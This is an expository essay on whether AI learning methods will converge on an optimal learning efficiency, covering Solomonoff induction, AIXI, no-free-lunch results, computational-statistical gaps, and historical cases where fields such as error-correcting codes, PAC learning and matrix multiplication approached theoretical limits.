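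All this explains delay well, but it doesn't show that better methods will be shut out permanently. Neural networks did eventually succeed. Chips wear out, so laboratories can change course every few years, and designing a new chip costs little compared with what the largest laboratories now spend on computing. Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for promising chips before those chips are widely available, which would help create a market for them.

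The pessimist can reply that neural networks were lucky, because demand for video games had funded the chips they needed. A better learning method might need a chip that no other industry wants. It is also hard to know how often good ideas have lost the hardware lottery, since those that never recovered tend to be forgotten.

### Progress by trial instead of theory

Another reason to expect the field to settle for less is that researchers might not realize they had. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that deep learning has advanced mainly by trial and error on benchmarks, standard tests with a numerical score. Researchers use the same scores to judge their systems and to decide what to change, so they can make steady improvements without understanding why the changes work. They also have less need for an explanation when adding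 data and computation reliably helps.

This kind of selection favours small changes to whatever already works. It also depends on the choice of tests. Nguyen cites evidence that slightly changing the set of tasks can reverse the ranking of methods. Nguyen also suggests that AI systems may still be poor at learning continually over long periods partly because there are no strong benchmarks for it.

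Deep learning has no theory like the one for coin flips, which shows how much room for improvement is left. Its most useful predictive tools are scaling laws, formulas for how a network's loss falls as it gets more data, parameters and computation. These can predict what the current recipe would achieve with ten times the computation, but not how much better a different recipe would be. If progress levelled off at 1% of the possible efficiency, the scaling laws wouldn't show that more was possible.

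Still, trial and error will improve learning efficiency if the tests reward it, which is roughly the purpose of Chollet's ARC puzzles. Nguyen also thinks the present emphasis on performance over theory is a historical accident that may not last, since earlier approaches relied much more on theory. The pessimistic forecast is therefore quite plausible for the next ten years, but much less so for the next fifty.

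### What each forecast predicts

Chollet's claim about replacing today's methods concerns the next fifty years, and the other arguments have no clear date, so the ten-year predictions below are extrapolations. A hybrid could also make the first two forecasts hard to tell apart. If a neural network guides a search for short programs, both sides might say the result supports their forecast. The fairest test would be whether the network or the search contributes more to solving unfamiliar tasks.

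| Forecast | Next ten years | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Another method replaces deep learning and approaches the optimum | A method that doesn't rely on training large networks matches the leading models on unfamiliar tasks, using far less data and computation | Well-funded alternatives still trail, while neural networks keep becoming more efficient |
| Deep learning approaches the optimum by itself | Neural networks need steadily less data and computation, even for rare and unfamiliar tasks | Networks improve on unfamiliar tasks only when laboratories add practice on similar ones |
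| The field settles for less | Efficiency gains shrink, and better methods work in small experiments but never get the chips and money to compete | A leading laboratory switches to a much more efficient method within a few years of its discovery |

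## Whether there is a single optimum to converge on

Chollet and the defenders of deep learning disagree about which methods will approach optimal learning efficiency, but both assume that a definite optimum exists. One does exist for learning the bias of a coin. For learning in general, the leading candidate is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It has a strong guarantee, but the guarantee weakens when the learner has to act as well as predict.

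### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a learner sees a sequence of zeros and ones and must predict the next symbol. Solomonoff's method works as follows:

1. Consider every program, in some fixed programming language, that could be producing the sequence.
2. Give each program a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048.
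3. After each symbol, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol. Then average the programs' predictions for the next symbol, counting each in proportion to its weight.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explains the weights with coin flips. If someone chose a program's bits by flipping a fair coin, the chance of getting a particular 10-bit program would be 1 in 1,024.

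Suppose a learner has only three programs, with invented lengths. One has 8 bits and prints only zeros, one has 10 bits and alternates between 0 and 1, and one has 13 bits and prints 0101 followed by ones forever. The all-zeros program starts with the most weight but loses all of it when the first 1 appears. After 0101, the alternating program has eight times the weight of the 13-bit program, so the learner gives the next bit an 8/9 (89%) probability of being 0. The full method has infinitely many programs, many of which predict with probabilities and so lose weight gradually.

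The guarantee follows from the starting weights. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that really generates the data. That program starts with a weight of 2^−K, so the learner always gives the data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true process gives them. Its total extra loss is therefore at most K bits, however long the sequence is. A standard inequality converts bits into squared errors. At each step, the squared difference between the learner's probability and the true one is at most (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, times the expected extra loss in bits. Adding up all the steps gives

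expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K,

plus a small constant.

For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 347. A probability that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the learner should be wrong by that much at most about 35,000 times, even if the sequence runs to a trillion symbols. This holds for every process that a computer could simulate, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance which one it faces. Hutter therefore considered sequence prediction solved, apart from the amount of computation required.

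Calculating the weights exactly would take infinite computation, because some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can distinguish them from slow programs that will eventually print one. A computer can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to calculate how close the approximation is.

### From predicting to acting

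Hutter extended the method to agents, which choose actions and receive rewards, and called the result AIXI. Each program now represents an environment that takes the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward. Shorter programs again get more weight, and any that contradict the agent's experience are ruled out. For each possible action, AIXI calculates the total reward it could expect if it acted as well as possible from then on, averaged over the remaining programs by weight. It takes the action with the highest total.

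AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff induction. Hutter designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Its computation time is on the order of t × 2^l. When l is 1,000, 2^l is about 10^301.

Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no program could learn significantly faster. But he noted that no agent can have a guarantee as strong as the one for prediction. A predictor sees the right answer even after a wrong guess, whereas an agent that chooses between two doors never learns what was behind the other, and may never recover if its door locks behind it. If the good door is on the left in one environment and on the right in another, no agent can do well in both.

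### No free lunch

A well-known result seems to rule out a best learner even for prediction. Suppose a program has studied some labelled photographs and must label three new leaves as oak or maple. There are eight possible combinations of true labels. If all eight are equally likely, any set of three guesses has three correct in one case, two in three cases, one in three cases, and none in one case. The average is 1.5 correct out of 3, however the program chose its guesses.

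David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 generalises this. Every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples. If a learner does better than another on some problems, it must do worse on others.

The theorem treats every labelling as equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues consider this assumption completely unrealistic in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Nearly all possible datasets are patternless noise. Fewer than one in 10^29 random strings can be compressed by even 100 bits, whereas real datasets usually compress well. A learner that favours simple explanations can therefore do well on most real problems in exchange for doing badly on noise that nobody needs to predict.

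They also tested whether one such preference works across very different subjects. They converted tables of data, such as records of flight delays, into images with one entry per pixel, and trained small image classifiers on them. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the classifiers' built-in assumptions about pictures were useless. The classifiers still did well on new examples, and their preference for simple solutions explained nearly all of this success. Language models have a similar preference. The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it, and even untrained networks favoured simple sequences.

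This is a convincing reply to the claim that no learner can be better than another overall. It doesn't show that one learner is best, because many learners favour simplicity but measure it differently. The best of them would be the one whose measure most closely matched the problems people actually have. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth. Agents that start with such knowledge would do better here at tasks such as driving a car.

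### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Solomonoff induction has a different prior in each language. This has a limited effect on prediction. Suppose a 500-bit translator can convert programs from one language into another. A process that takes 1,000 bits to describe in the first language takes at most 1,500 in the second, which raises the bound on total squared error from 347 to 520, a negligible difference over a billion symbols.

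The choice of programming language used to describe processes matters a lot more when examples are scarce. Someone could pick any process and design a language in which it has a one-bit program, and a learner using that language would recognise the process almost immediately. A very sample-efficient learner might simply have a language that suits its tasks.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the wrong language can make AIXI stick to almost any habit, even a very bad one. Suppose the habit is always to press the left of two buttons, which AIXI expects to give a reward of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the right button would really give 0.9. The language can add an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left but gives no reward ever again once it presses right. If that environment has about 95% of the weight, AIXI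 expects at most 0.05 from pressing right, so it presses left. As long as it does, the added environment and the normal ones make identical predictions, so AIXI never discovers its mistake.

The language that produces this behaviour isn't very strange, since in this example it makes ordinary programs only about five bits longer. Those extra bits would raise the bound on Solomonoff induction's total squared error by less than two, but the language stops AIXI from ever trying the better button.

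Legg and Hutter measured an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Leike and Hutter later showed that, with a suitable choice of language for describing the environments, a program that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score and AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the bottom. They also showed that every agent is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because for any agent there is an environment that rewards its particular choices and punishes different ones. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish it from other agents.

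One remedy is to allow only natural languages, such as those with a short translator to and from some reference language, but someone would still have to choose the reference language. Another is to make the agent explore more, which can guarantee that its average performance eventually approaches the best possible. But Leike and Hutter warn that such an agent would have to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. In a large class of environments where every mistake is reversible, however, an agent that cares enough about the distant future approaches the best possible reward.

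Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, holds that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior, a standard that many learners could meet. Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than one that knew its environment from the start, averaged over the environments in the prior. Kosoy thinks deep reinforcement learning meets this standard, although nobody yet knows how to describe its prior or how fast its regret shrinks.

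If Kosoy is right, deep learning is already optimal in a fairly weak sense. Laplace's rule and the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule both meet this standard because their regret per coin flip vanishes, even though one learns faster. An agent that needs a billion attempts can meet the same standard as one that needs a thousand, despite being much less efficient at learning. Each algorithm can also have its own prior, so the standard doesn't identify a single best algorithm.

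### Why powerful predictors are complicated

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and in general no simple, computable method is nearly as good. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a short proof. For any computable predictor, one can write a second program that runs it on the sequence so far, then prints the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong.

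For any predictor, a program only a few bits longer can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a program of roughly 1,000 bits. To learn every sequence with a program of up to 10,000 bits, a predictor must be about 10,000 bits long, even with unlimited time and data.

Legg also found that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. That allows about 10^30 steps for the hundredth symbol, so the sequences it can't learn are practically impossible to generate. This means a learner that only has to deal with the real world can be simple, so the previous result doesn't rule out Chollet's hope that the core of general intelligence is a short program.

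Legg's short program is too slow to use. To predict the symbol after the hundredth, it runs about 2^101 programs for up to 2^101 steps each, or some 10^60 steps. If the predictor must also be fast, the original argument applies again, because the program that prints the opposite of each prediction takes barely longer to run than the predictor. Every fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is almost as fast to generate.

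Legg also showed that beyond a complexity of around 1,000 bits, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That would make it harder to know when research had reached the optimum, although the result concerns predictors that can also learn sequences nobody could generate in practice.

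### What the data allow and what a fast learner can find

Even when a dataset contains enough information to solve a problem, finding the solution may take too long. The standard example is the planted clique problem. Take a million people and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether they know each other. Then secretly choose a group and make all its members know one another. The task is to find the group, or clique, from the list of who knows whom.

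*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains that the largest clique to arise by chance among n people has about 2 log₂ n members, or about 40 for a million people. A slightly larger planted clique can therefore be identified in principle by checking every possible group. But there are about 10^192 groups of 40 people, and known cleverer searches still take far too long. The known fast methods, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, need a clique of roughly √n people, or 1,000 for a million people.

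The reason is random variation in how many people each person knows. The number is about 500,000, give or take 500. Being in a 1,000-person clique adds about 500 acquaintances, as much as the random variation, and a good method can detect the increase by combining evidence from many people. Being in a 40-person clique adds only about 20, which is small compared with the variation.

More computation helps a little. A searcher who correctly guesses two members of the clique can discard everyone who doesn't know both, which leaves about 250,000 people and reduces the required clique size to about 500. But there are 500 billion pairs to try, and halving the required size again multiplies the work by billions.

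Nobody has proved that a much better fast method is impossible. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) describes the impossibility as a widely believed conjecture, and *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) notes that several ways of analysing algorithms provide evidence for it. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. According to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026), Claude and OpenAI's AI each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026, but P versus NP remained open.

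Some gaps exist only because nobody has found the right algorithm yet. In one problem from wireless communication, a receiver must recover N bits after a channel has mixed them together and added noise. Trying all 2^N combinations works once the signal is strong enough, but for about 25 years the best fast methods needed twice the theoretical minimum signal strength. 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-5.6和Fable联手，解决了一道悬了25年的数学难题* (2026) that Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research, working with GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, proved that a fast method can reach the minimum. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) finds no gap at all for several kinds of hidden pattern, including a star, in which one node connects to many others.

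Limited memory can also constrain a learner, and the proof of this doesn't rely on any conjecture. Suppose a learner must discover a secret string of 1,000 bits. Each example gives a random set of positions and whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. A learner that stores slightly more than 1,000 examples, about a million bits, can solve for the string with simple algebra. Ran Raz proved in 2016 that for a string of n bits, a learner with at most n²/25 bits of memory (40,000 in this case) needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that OpenAI's model produced, includes a similar trade-off between memory and examples for fitting a numerical formula to data.

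### When structure looks like noise

Encryption creates the largest gaps between Solomonoff induction and fast learners. A pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. If the generator and key together take 1,000 bits to describe, Solomonoff induction would have a total squared error of at most about 347. A fast learner could do no better than give each bit about a 50% chance of being 1, so its squared error would be about 0.25 per bit, or 250,000 over the whole sequence.

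*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that how much there is to learn from data depends on how much computation the learner can do. Its definition adds a time limit to the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model that minimizes the total length of the model and the data encoded with it. The length of the best model within the time limit is the data's epiplexity, the structure that the learner can extract. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the learner. The paper proves that a pseudorandom sequence has almost no epiplexity for a fast learner and nearly the maximum entropy. The proof assumes that generators of such sequences exist, as does most modern cryptography.

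Few people need a learner that breaks codes, but much simpler processes can look just as random. Finzi and colleagues experimented with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps:

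| Rule | What happened in training | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the row | Little |
| 30 | The model made no progress | None |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly as computation increased | A lot |

With unlimited computation, all three rules would be about equally easy. The experiment used only one kind of learner, so another fast method might do better on rule 30. However, researchers believe running rule 30 backwards is hard for any fast method.

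More computation can also change what a learner should learn. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules produce moving shapes called gliders. A learner with unlimited computation could simulate every cell without the idea of a glider, but a limited learner can predict much more if it learns how gliders behave. The best limited learner may therefore be quite different from a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction.

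### Optimal up to a constant

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that is both universal and computable, and optimal up to a constant factor, for problems whose solutions a computer can check. It runs every program at once and gives each a share of the time that halves with each extra bit of program length. If a program of l bits would solve the problem in t steps, the search solves it in roughly 2^l × t steps. No other method can beat it by more than a fixed factor, however large the problem gets, but that factor is about 10^30 for a 100-bit program.

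In 2002 Hutter published an algorithm that replaces this enormous factor with 5. It searches for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem and finishes within a certain time, while running the fastest program it has found. On large enough problems, it takes about five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof. But the time it spends searching for proofs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, the search may take on the order of 2^1000 steps before the guarantee becomes useful.

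A theorist can reasonably call both methods optimal, but laboratories cannot use them because this definition of optimality ignores the factors that laboratories care about. Even a method that made training ten times cheaper, which would be a major commercial advance, would count as no improvement under this definition.

### The best program for a given machine

In the mid-1990s Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a definition that keeps those factors. Given a machine, an environment and a way of scoring results, a program is bounded optimal if no other program would achieve a higher expected score on that machine. Such a program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must have the highest score.

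The optimum for a single task can depend on the hardware. Suppose a machine sorts letters that arrive one every two seconds. One program takes one second per letter and reads 90% of addresses correctly. Another reads 99% correctly but takes three seconds, so it can process at most two-thirds of the letters. The first program is better on this machine. On a machine twice as fast, the second program takes only 1.5 seconds per letter and becomes the better choice.

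To make the definition less sensitive to such details, Russell and Subramanian also considered programs that would match the best one if they ran on a machine a fixed number of times faster. This makes near-optimal programs easier to design and combine, but it brings back an unspecified constant factor.

Bounded optimality also ignores how hard it is to find the best program. A machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has up to 2^1000 possible programs, too many to try them all. Researchers or an individual learner might stop at a program that is good but not optimal. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a learner's behaviour as having converged when the number of internal states needed to produce its future behaviour can no longer fall. For a learner with finite memory, that number is finite and never rises, so every such learner must eventually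 converge in this sense, even if its behaviour is poor.

### Which optimum research could approach

The word "optimum" can therefore refer to several things:

| Meaning | Does it exist? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The best prediction from the data, with unlimited computation | Yes, once someone chooses a programming language | No computer can achieve it |
| The best agent in every possible environment | No | – |
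| Vanishing regret in the long run | Yes, for suitable environments, and many learners may achieve it | How fast they learn |
| The fastest general method, up to a constant | Yes, for well-defined problems | The constant can be astronomically large |
| The best program for a given machine and set of tasks | Yes, though several programs may tie | The answer changes with the machine and the tasks |

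The convergence thesis is most plausible if it refers to the best program for a given machine and set of tasks. This version is close to what laboratories want, and doesn't require a learner that can handle noise, encrypted messages or every imaginable environment. Even then, there may be more than one optimum. Suppose one method learns a task from 1,000 examples in an hour, while another needs 100 examples but takes 1,000 hours. Both could be impossible to improve. A company with plenty of data might choose the first, and a hospital with few patients might choose the second.

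Research would then converge on a frontier of best trade-offs between data and computation. Methods could approach that frontier without becoming more alike. One laboratory might reach it with a large neural network and another with a slow search for short programs. The best choice of method would also change as chips became cheaper, data became scarcer or people wanted help with new tasks.

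## Fields that reached their theoretical limits, and fields that have not

Several technical fields have had a limit to aim at. Their histories give some evidence on whether research tends to reach a known optimum, how long that takes, and whether the final gains come in several steps or one jump. The record is encouraging where the limit had been proved, but researchers' guesses about unproved limits were sometimes badly wrong.

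### Error-correcting codes

Suppose a noisy radio link flips 11% of the bits sent over it. Sending every bit three times and taking the majority leaves 3.4% of the message wrong, and sending it five times leaves 1.1%. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that a sender can make errors as rare as they like without sending ever more bits per bit of message. On this link, two transmitted bits per bit of message are enough if the code works on long enough blocks, but no code can do it with noticeably fewer.

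In his proof, Shannon picked codes at random and showed that they work well on average. But the receiver would have to compare each block with every possible message, and there are 2^1000 possible 1,000-bit messages. So engineers knew the exact limit but had no practical way to reach it. Solomonoff induction leaves AI research in roughly the same position.

Robert Gallager found most of the answer in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT. His codes impose many small checks, each of which requires a handful of bits to contain an even number of ones. The receiver starts with a probability for every bit and uses the checks to revise it. If a check covers three bits, and the first is 95% likely to be 1 and the second 95% likely to be 0, then the third is about 90% likely to be 1. The work in each round of revisions grows roughly in proportion to the length of the block, so long blocks are practical.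 But they weren't practical on the computers of 1960, and almost everyone ignored Gallager's codes for three decades, much as researchers neglected neural networks until the right chips were available.

Engineers measure the distance to Shannon's limit in decibels of extra transmitter power, where 10 decibels is a factor of ten. Without any code, a typical link needs about nine times the minimum power to reach one error in 100,000 bits. Spacecraft codes of the 1980s needed a little under twice the minimum. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, in which two simple decoders repeatedly exchange probabilities. These needed only about 0.7 decibels, or 17%, more power than the minimum, and many specialists didn't believe the result until they had reproduced it. Other researchers soon rediscovered Gallager's codes. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues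 designed one that, for extremely long blocks, should come within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, or 0.1% in power. In a simulation with blocks of 10 million bits, it came within 0.04 decibels.

Getting that close to the limit took 53 years, with decades of gradual improvement, one jump, and then a quick series of refinements. For some uses, such as phone calls, waiting for 10 million bits to arrive would cause too much delay, so real systems use shorter blocks and operate further from the limit.

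### Learning from labelled examples

Learning theory has had a similar success. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a model called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner receives random examples, all labelled by one unknown rule from a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a classifier with an error rate of at most ε, whatever the rule is and whatever distribution the examples are drawn from.

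The VC dimension, d, measures the richness of the class. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "True if above some threshold" have d = 1, because they can label a single point either way but can never label the lower of two points True and the higher one False.

The obvious method is to pick any rule in the class that fits all the examples. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples it needs is

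(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

In 1989 two groups of theorists proved lower bounds which together imply that every learner needs, again up to a constant,

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

One formula multiplies d by an extra factor of ln(1/ε), which is 4.6 at an error rate ε of 1%. At that error rate and 95% confidence, a class with d = 10 needs about 4,900 examples by the formula with the extra factor and 1,300 by the other, ignoring constant factors.

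*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) closed the gap with a learner that needs only the smaller number of examples, up to a constant. The learner trains many classifiers on carefully chosen, overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Classifiers trained on partly different data seldom make a mistake on the same new example, so the vote is more accurate than the individual classifiers. Shortly before, Hans Simon had removed nearly all of the gap with a simpler voting scheme, after more than 25 years of little progress on the general problem.

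Hanneke's learner is slow. With a million examples it would have to train about 57,000 classifiers. But Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that a much older method is optimal too. Leo Breiman had introduced bagging in 1996. It draws random samples from the training data, allowing repeats, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote. Larsen's theorem asks for only about 315 classifiers in the same case. So practitioners had been using an optimal learner for twenty years before theorists proved that one existed. (Averaging several neural networks, which did so well when text was scarce, is a close relative of bagging.)

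This is a weaker success than the one in coding. "Optimal" here ignores constant factors, and the constants in the proofs differ widely. It also refers to the worst case and assumes that the class contains a perfectly correct rule. A neural network with a billion parameters typically has a VC dimension of at least a billion, so the 1989 bound implies that, for some rule and some source of data, reaching 1% error would require more than 3 billion examples. Real networks often need far fewer because real problems are much easier than the worst case. The problem that theorists solved therefore only loosely resembles practical learning.

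### Convex optimisation

Training a neural network means looking for the lowest point of a very complicated landscape. Convex optimisation deals with the easy case, in which the landscape is a single bowl and a method can ask for the slope at any point. Plain gradient descent steps downhill each time. Let L be the fastest rate at which the slope can change and R the distance from the start to the lowest point. After k steps, the remaining height above the lowest point is at most

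L R² / (2k).

In the late 1970s Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved that methods using only slopes can't, in the worst case, shrink the error faster than in proportion to 1/k². Plain gradient descent was far from that. Yurii Nesterov matched the rate in 1983 with a small change. His method carries on a little way in the direction of its last move before measuring the slope, and its error is at most

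2 L R² / (k + 1)².

If L R² is 1 and the target error is one millionth, the first formula gives 500,000 steps and the second about 1,400.

A standard version of the lower bound did not rule out a method that needed only about 300 steps. Donghwan Kim and Jeffrey Fessler published a method in 2016 that needs about 1,000, and in 2017 Yoel Drori proved that no other method has a better worst case. Researchers took a few years to go from the bound to a method with the right rate, and then more than thirty years to remove a final factor of about 1.4.

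An engineer would notice the drop from 500,000 steps to 1,400 but might well ignore the one from 1,400 to 1,000. The result also doesn't carry over to deep learning, whose loss landscapes aren't bowl-shaped, although many laboratories train networks with a similar kind of momentum.

### Matrix multiplication

Neural networks multiply tables of numbers called matrices. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that after cutting each matrix into quarters, one can compute the product with seven multiplications of quarters instead of the usual eight. If the same method is used to multiply the quarters, and their quarters in turn, doubling n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n^2.81. The smallest achievable power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n²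 entries.

For decades many researchers believed that the exponent of matrix multiplication was exactly 2. One of them, Chris Umans of Caltech, told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." But progress towards 2 had nearly stopped. Refinements of a single technique lowered the record from about 2.376 in 1990 to 2.3712 in 2026.

Then OpenAI's model moved it to 2.25 within a few weeks, starting from fast ways to multiply polynomials. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the result into an explicit algorithm. Its main ingredient gets c + 2 polynomial products, one of them only in part, out of c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the trick in many variables gives an exponent as close as one likes to

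(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the record reached after 36 years of refinement. At c = 100 it is 2.261, and it tends to 9/4 as c grows.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is also the minimum exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. Any faster algorithm could be used to compress certain networks that test whether the items in a list are all different, and repeated compression would make them smaller than the proven minimum size for such networks. For tables with any number of rows, n, the proof also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million when n is 10,000.

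| Method or bound | Exponent | Multiplications for n = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Record before OpenAI's results | 2.3712 | 3.1 billion |
| True exponent, proved in 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 100 million |

In 2025, the field's record was only 0.12 above the optimum, but it seemed to be 0.37 above it.

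None of this reduces the computation needed to train neural networks. Pass describes the new algorithm as "galactic", meaning that its constant factors are so large that it would be faster only on absurdly large tables. AI laboratories still mostly use the ordinary method because it suits their chips, so practice has barely moved from the top row of the table even though the theory has reached its optimum.

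### Limits that turned out not to be limits

A guessed limit can also be too pessimistic. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, takes on the order of N log N operations for N measurements. That figure stood from the 1960s until 2026, long enough to look final. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI's model found a method that needs only about N √(log N) operations and proved that it is essentially the best possible. For a million measurements, that means about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

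Whole-number multiplication is an even better warning against treating a conjectured limit as a proven one. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least on the order of n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached that speed in 2019, but *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a method that goes below n log n.

Many other supposed limits in computer science rest on unproved assumptions. One of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers often called an algorithm optimal because a faster one would have contradicted the hypothesis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from October 2026, announced that the hypothesis is false. These algorithms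 may still be the best possible, but the usual reason for thinking so no longer holds.

This complicates the convergence thesis. If learning methods stopped improving for twenty years, many people would conclude that they had reached their limit, but the Fourier transform shows that even sixty years without improvement would be poor evidence of a limit.

### Linear programming

Linear programming finds the best plan when all the constraints are simple sums. For example, it can find how much of each product a factory should make given its stocks of materials. The allowed plans can be pictured as a solid with flat faces. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves along the edges of this solid from corner to corner, improving the plan at each step. The method is usually fast, but for a long time nobody could explain why.

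In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the running time of a different method never grows faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. That size included the number of digits, so writing the quantities to 300 digits instead of 3 could increase the number of arithmetic steps, even with the same factory and the same number of constraints. An algorithm without this defect is called strongly polynomial, and finding one became one of the main open problems in optimisation.

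On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two corners of a polytope. Kalai had run a public online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, but it didn't settle the question (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that, because of the disproof, no simplex method that only visits exact corners can be guaranteed to run reasonably fast.

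Huiberts expects little effect on practice, because the smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and commercial software doesn't follow the textbook method. For example, the software shifts the constraints very slightly before starting, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that this makes the simplex method reasonably fast. In *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (2026), Huiberts describes deriving such guarantees from assumptions in the software's manuals.

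The fastest possible algorithm for linear programming is still unknown. A strongly polynomial algorithm meets an important standard, but a faster one may still exist. On the problems that companies actually solve, the software may be close to the best possible speed or ten times slower, and we can't tell from the new theorems which is true.

### A larger sample

Famous cases like these tend to have satisfying endings. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson tried to be more systematic in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

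By that standard improvements were rare. The average family had only 1.44 of them after its first algorithm. About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved so much that they became useful for quite different things. How much an improvement was worth depended heavily on the size of the problem:

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
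|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

This fits the detailed histories fairly well. A field with only one or two recorded improvements must have made most of its progress in jumps, and a yearly average hides the long periods without improvement.

The half of algorithm families that hardly improved is harder to interpret. Some were probably optimal from the start. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, already comes very close to the minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a list. Others may have stalled far from their limits. Sherry and Thompson's measure also ignores constant factors, so it would not count a method that always took a tenth as many steps, but would fully count a galactic algorithm, which is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

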